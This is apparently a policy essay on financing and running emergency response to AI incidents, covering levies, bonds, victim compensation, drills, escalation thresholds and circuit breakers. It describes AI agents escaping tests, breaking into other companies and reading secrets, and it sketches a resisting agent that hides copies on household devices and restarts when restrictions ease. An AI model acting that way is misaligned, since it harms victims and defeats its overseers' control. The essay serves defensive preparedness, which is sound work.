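A levy on developers would be small. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer earning $30 billion a year would pay $30 million, more than Congress gave the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund each year. Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A small company that gives away a powerful model might owe nothing, while a large one with excellent controls would pay the most. The levy could instead depend partly on how much a developer tests agents with hacking tools, though this would give developers an incentive to relabel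 those tests.

After the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989, the US Congress financed the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund largely through a small tax on each barrel of oil. The Coast Guard can use part of the money to start a clean-up without waiting for Congress to vote. The government then tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. People who have lost income or property can claim from the fund if the polluter does not pay them. This is a good model for AI because the fund can help victims before anyone decides who is liable.

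Insurance puts a price on risk, and a good insurer can insist on better controls. It is less suited to funding the first response to an incident, because insurers normally check a claim before paying. They may argue with the developer for months over whether an agent's break-in counts as a cyberattack, an accident or an uninsured experiment. A single popular model can also fail at thousands of customers at once, and insurers dislike losses that happen at the same time. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. The American nuclear industry has a partial answer to large shared losses. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute.

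A bond sets money aside before an incident. Before they start to mine, American coal companies have to provide a financial guarantee that the land will be restored. Similarly, a developer could deposit $10 million before a risky test and get it back a few months afterward if no victim had come forward. If raising that money cost 8% a year, a six-month deposit would cost $400,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university laboratory might have to cancel the test. The size of the bond should therefore depend on what the agents can reach, so that a well-isolated test needs only a small one. However, Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in, so a six-month bond would have been returned too soon.

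None of these sources is enough alone. A reasonable arrangement would use public money to start the fund and a levy to keep it full, then recover as much of the cost as possible from the developer responsible. Insurance could help the developer pay. This combination is only a proposal, and a government would need to test whether a levy raises enough in a bad year for the industry.

### Victims and moral hazard

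A company hacked by an escaped AI agent may need money within days to hire investigators, replace machines and warn its customers. It could sue the developer, but it might not know whom to sue, and a small company might close before the case ends. Compensation is not among the ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA.

A fund could offer each victim a first payment of perhaps $50,000 on simple proof of the break-in, and a larger one after an investigator had inspected the damage. Any later compensation from the developer would first repay the fund, so nobody would collect twice. Victims could still sue for the rest of their losses. The fund should also cover people who lose a service when responders shut a model down, since they may have had nothing to do with the developer or the decision.

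The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Suppose an incident would cost victims $10 million, and a developer can spend $2 million on controls that reduce its chance from 40% to 10%. The controls prevent an average of $3 million in damage, so a developer that has to pay for all the damage will buy them. If a public fund pays 80% and doesn't require repayment, the controls save the developer an average of only $600,000, which is less than the $2 million they cost, so it has a financial reason to skip them.

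The fund can restore that incentive by billing the developer. If it recovers 80% of what it pays out, the developer bears 84% of the damage and saves about $2.5 million by buying the controls. The fund needs good evidence and lawyers to recover the money, and it will fail if the developer is bankrupt or anonymous. A levy that rises after a preventable incident would help with developers that stay in business.

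A company that expects free help could also spend less on its own security. Requiring it to cover the first few thousand dollars and fix the weakness that led to the incident would limit this, although the requirement should not delay the first payment. The law behind the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund has a related safeguard. Public bodies must use the fund's money in addition to their other funding for the response, so a state cannot use it to replace its own contribution.

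Moral hazard would exist even without a fund. After a disaster, a government often pays anyway, under pressure and without having agreed on limits or on recovering the cost. Developers that expect such a rescue already have some reason to be careless. Rules written in advance can at least make clear that aid is for victims and that the government will bill the developer.

### Why preparedness is short of money

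Voters give politicians little reason to fund reserve capacity. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra combined US county election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage.

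The $15 figure is for natural disasters and depends on assumptions about how long the benefits last, so it shouldn't be applied to AI. The finding about voters is easier to apply. People notice relief cheques, but hardly anyone notices an incident that responders stopped early. A politician who put $20 million into an AI fund might have to justify it for years while it went unused. This is a good argument for automatic refills and a levy, since neither depends on voters' gratitude every year.

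Policy experts have also given the question little attention. CNAS wanted the government to fund its AI evaluation centre properly and run regular exercises, but none of CNAS's nine recommendations was for an emergency fund.

That centre's budget indicates the scale of current American spending. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn, when it took a new name that includes "Super Intelligence". The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the centre's funding at about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. A third of this was a loan from a government technology fund. One response like the example in the first table would use a quarter of the year's funding.

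The administration requested $27 million for the centre for 2027. The Institute for Progress estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year to do everything the government had asked of it. Most of this would pay for staff and routine testing, and the estimate has no separate line for emergencies. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, the centre would receive about $850 million.

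In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm. Authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. In early December Congress had not settled its budget for 2027, and the government was running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes.

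If an incident happened before Congress agreed, the Commerce Department might be able to draw on its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund. The Institute for Progress says this fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments and could pay for surge capacity at the centre. Commerce officials should find out now whether it could cover contractors and aid to victims, and who would have to approve the spending.

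## Testing the reserve and deciding when to use it

To check whether an emergency fund can pay a hacked company within three days, an official can send $100 to a volunteer company and time the payment. Many organisations settle for an assessment, in which somebody confirms that the plan, contracts and backups exist. FedScoop's commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that an assessment can't show whether defences and response procedures will work together.

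| Test | What people do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Talk through an invented incident | Two people who each think they are in charge |
| Live drill | Stop a harmless agent in a copy of the real systems | A stop control that misses some machines |
| Unannounced call-out | Answer a page on a Sunday night and start work | Old phone numbers and expired passwords |
| Timed restoration | Bring back an old model | Missing software or too few machines |
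| Test payment | Send a small sum to a volunteer "victim" | A form that nobody can approve at a weekend |

For a live drill, a developer could release a scripted program that behaves like an escaped agent, scanning a copy of the internal network and trying fake passwords. A drill that restores an old model should be timed from the order to restore it until the model is answering real users, because loading the file is easier than the rest of the process.

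Frequent drills may lead responders to assume that the next alarm is also a drill. Something similar happened in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced a real warning to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. Responders should treat every alarm as real until a named controller tells them otherwise.

### What discussion exercises have shown

In June 2024 CISA ran the US government's first discussion exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They came from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice departments and companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services. The participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

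CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which included companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft playbook. CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 but released it on 14 January 2025. The playbook describes voluntary ways to share information about AI threats (CISA, 2025). CISA's accounts of the two exercises list aims and participants but no response times or failures, so outsiders can learn little from them about how well the participants performed.

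OpenAI took part in the first exercise. Two years later, its responders did not know what another team at the company had seen in May. The exercise was about sharing information between organisations, so this doesn't mean it failed. But an exercise held in one room at an agreed time can't show that a warning never reaches the on-call engineer.

Discussion exercises have other limitations. Participants can say "we would restore last month's model" without anyone loading it, and the exercises don't test what happens when people are asleep, on holiday or busy with another incident. They are still worth holding because they are cheap and good at exposing confusion about who has authority. *Train as you fight* (2026), another commentary, recommends adding realistic, military-style exercises to find the problems that checklists and plans miss.

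Published accounts of more recent exercises contain little that a planner could use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran two discussion exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that these revealed a real gap in how people understood the consequences. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure. The attackers used AI, but the crisis was about Taiwan.

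*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI also runs preparedness exercises, in which the company says its teams work through a range of scenarios. Curi also reports that executives at several companies are planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, focusing on educating Congress. This political planning may be sensible for the companies, but it won't help anyone stop an AI agent.

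### How many countries have practised

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares the preparedness of 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Around 40% of the countries had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed:

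- an emergency plan that covers AI;
- at least one exercise with an AI scenario, or one real AI incident that it had handled, since 2024;
- coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or a record of recovery.

About ten of the 24 countries therefore have a plan and some practice. The comparison doesn't report plans and practice separately, so it doesn't show how many others have a plan they have never used. Seven countries met a separate standard for cross-border work, which required a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Sixteen had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, which is more than have shown they can respond to incidents. Only six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

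A single exercise in more than two years counted as practice, which is a lenient standard. But some governments keep their emergency plans secret, and the researchers warn that finding no evidence doesn't prove a country has no arrangements. They also chose countries partly because public information about them was available, so the share among all countries is probably lower.

AI agencies could test their reserves with the kind of exercise used in public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, which tested how countries passed on information, mobilised staff and coordinated across borders.

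### A short set of measures

A reserve's holder could track six numbers. The targets below are proposals, and the real cases are only rough comparisons.

| Measure | Real case | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to first agents stopped | 5½ hours (OpenAI, 19 July) | 15 minutes |
| Call-out to the first ten cleared experts at work | — | 24 hours |
| Order to restored service | About 24 hours (GPT-4o) | 4 hours |
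| Request to outside reviewers reading transcripts | At least 8 days (METR and OpenAI) | 2 days |
| Discovery to first warning to a victim | 9 or 10 days (false police tip) | 24 hours |
| Claim to money in a victim's account | About 15 weeks from first reported cases (World Bank pandemic insurance) | 3 days |

One year of successful drills is weak evidence that a reserve is reliable, because a reserve that works only 80% of the time would pass four quarterly drills in a row 41% of the time. Recording how long each call-out takes helps, because an increase from nine hours in spring to 14 in autumn is a warning even if both times met the target. Simple tests, such as paging the on-call engineer, can happen every month.

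### Deciding when to activate the reserve

A reserve also needs an activation threshold, which is the evidence or event that permits or requires its use. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and experts disagreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best.

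It is hard to write a trigger for an incident that nobody has defined. Somani and colleagues recommend starting with a shared definition and criteria for detection, then having developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Newer laws set triggers for reporting an incident, but managers still need separate criteria for when to call people in.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs of lost control seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated cases in real use. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 signs include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A planner could attach an action to each level, such as putting staff on standby at level 3 and calling them in at level 4.

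The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because the agents were running in a test, which suggests level 1, but they harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. Anyone using the levels as triggers should go by where the effects occur.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order, then escalates the incident, alerts other countries, or discards it. Three kinds of event lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: theft of a model's weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The idea comes from international health rules, under which a single case of smallpox requires notification.

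Other criteria include how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Assessors can also combine small incidents with the same cause. For example, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate as moderate harm, but together the images were severe enough to escalate.

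Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, some of them clusters of related incidents. The criteria led them to escalate five, issue alerts for two and discard three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, and less well for ongoing harm with no clear start or end. For example, roughly 500,000 people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a simple trigger would either stay on permanently or never activate. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when the rate rises beyond an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses, but this requires a baseline that nobody has yet established.

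The test is small, and other assessors might have judged the same cases differently. The order of the questions could also cause trouble, because the first is whether AI was a cause. The team discarded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Such uncertainty is normal in the first days of an incident. The criteria allow for different degrees of confidence, and a duty officer should treat "not yet known" as a reason to keep looking.

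In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He separates accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For a system that resists, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

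He also sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by disconnecting networks or whole cloud regions, and Class 2 shuts down infrastructure such as power, probably harming billions of people. The published responses to the 2026 incidents all appear to be Class 0.

Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. Anthropic did not withdraw its first judgement of why its models had broken into other companies' systems until September. The first measures should therefore work in both cases. A developer can pause the agents automatically, as it would for an accident, and keep them paused until somebody has checked them, as it would for an adversary.

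### False alarms and missed alarms

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so a planner still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The rule for when an emergency fund should pay early applies here too. If acting on a false alarm costs *F* and acting on a real one prevents damage of *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the alarm is real meets this condition:

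*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose an agent may be attacking an outside company, and it will take five days to establish whose agent it is. If the attack is real, waiting for certainty costs $1 million at $200,000 of damage a day, or $100 million at $20 million a day. The table assumes that each action would prevent all of this damage. The $41 million is the lost income from the earlier 24-hour outage example, and the other costs are invented.

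| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Threshold, $1 million at stake | Threshold, $100 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test run and copy its logs | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Stop all similar tests for a day | $50,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Call in the reserve | $200,000 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Withdraw a public model for a day | $41 million | 98% | 29% |

The threshold for calling in the reserve also depends on how long attribution takes. At $200,000 a day, the threshold is 50% if investigators can identify the attacker in one day, 17% if they need five and 9% if they need ten. Slow attribution is therefore a reason to act on weaker evidence, although an official may be tempted to wait longer.

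A single alarm is often very weak evidence. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July search were bad. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,415 alarms, and only about five of them, or 0.4%, would be real. With $1 million at stake, a 0.4% chance justifies pausing the flagged run but nothing more expensive.

Now suppose an engineer finds that the test machine has been sending data to an outside server, which is 100 times as likely if the agent has escaped as if it hasn't. The probability of an escape rises to about 28%. That is high enough to justify stopping similar tests and calling in the reserve, but not withdrawing a public model. If $100 million were at stake, it would almost justify withdrawing the model too.

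The formula doesn't account for fatigue. With $100 million at stake, following it would mean calling in the reserve after every one of the 1,415 alarms, and people would soon stop answering. It is usually better to check each alarm a second time before calling in the reserve, as long as the check takes only minutes. A developer left to set its own threshold will also tend to set it too high, because outsiders suffer much of the damage from missed alarms.

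Nobody can calculate probabilities reliably at three in the morning, so the written rule should name events:

- One alarm pauses the run.
- An alarm plus unexplained outside traffic permits the duty officer to call in the reserve.
- Confirmed entry into another organisation's systems requires her to call it in and warn the victim, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

### Incidents faster than people

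An AI incident may end, or become impossible to stop, before responders can assemble. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert on 19 July, and Anthropic's break-ins had ended long before anyone noticed them. Experts who needed 24 hours to gather would have prevented none of this. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

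Automation is a better way to stop a live agent than relying on people, and other industries already use it. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A developer's circuit breaker could pause any run that contacts an unapproved address, cancel its passwords and cut its network connection. Gruetzemacher adds that if the breaker itself fails or someone tampers with it, the system should disconnect by default.

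An automatic pause at the 19 July alert would probably have come before the agents read the secrets. It would also have interrupted some legitimate tests, which is acceptable if they can be restarted in minutes. But an automatic breaker can act only on what a monitor detects, and in 2026 many incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

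Some decisions are too important to automate, but leaders can authorise them beforehand. An on-call engineer can have standing permission to stop every test in the company, and lawyers can approve a template for warning victims. Preparing for the side effects of a shutdown also helps. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order one if they know the harm will be manageable. If a hospital uses a model to sort messages and has practised doing it by hand, it is easier for someone else to switch off the model when it becomes dangerous.

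Responders cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or erase another laboratory's knowledge of a discovery. Curi mentions a bipartisan US bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that restarts it when news reports suggest that restrictions are easing. For cases in which people could never regain control, he offers precautions, such as physical switches for shutting down power supplies, but no response plan.

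Responders who arrive late can still find victims, repair systems and search for similar cases. If an automatic breaker has stopped the agent, a reserve that assembles within a day is fast enough for nearly all of this work.

### Standing down

To avoid a restart as hasty as OpenAI's in July, the person who declares an incident over should not be in charge of the work that the response is delaying. In a company, the head of security could make the decision, with the agreement of someone who took no part in the response. In a government, the head of the agency that activated the reserve could make it.

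Before ending the response, they should have evidence that:

- testers have tried to repeat the failure and could not;
- staff have accounted for every copy of the model, including little-used ones like the checkpoint that OpenAI missed;
- someone has reached every known victim, or has recorded the attempts.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat forces responders to start over. He suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" while checks continue. A developer could do this by running its first new tests without a network connection. It could also release contractors and borrowed machines immediately but keep extra monitoring for another month.

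Refilling should begin the same day, with a list of what the response used up, such as days on a forensic firm's contract. The developer should postpone its riskiest tests until the reserve is back above an agreed minimum, which would give managers who want those tests a reason to help refill it.

A review within a month should then change what the reserve contains. Each lesson needs an owner, a deadline and a drill that tests for the same weakness. For example, if responders lost a day because nobody could find an old model's software, the next restoration test should use that model. At least half of the following year's drills should involve failures unlike any the organisation has had. The review should also remove items that are no longer useful, such as a monitor that doesn't work with current models, because every item takes time to maintain and test.
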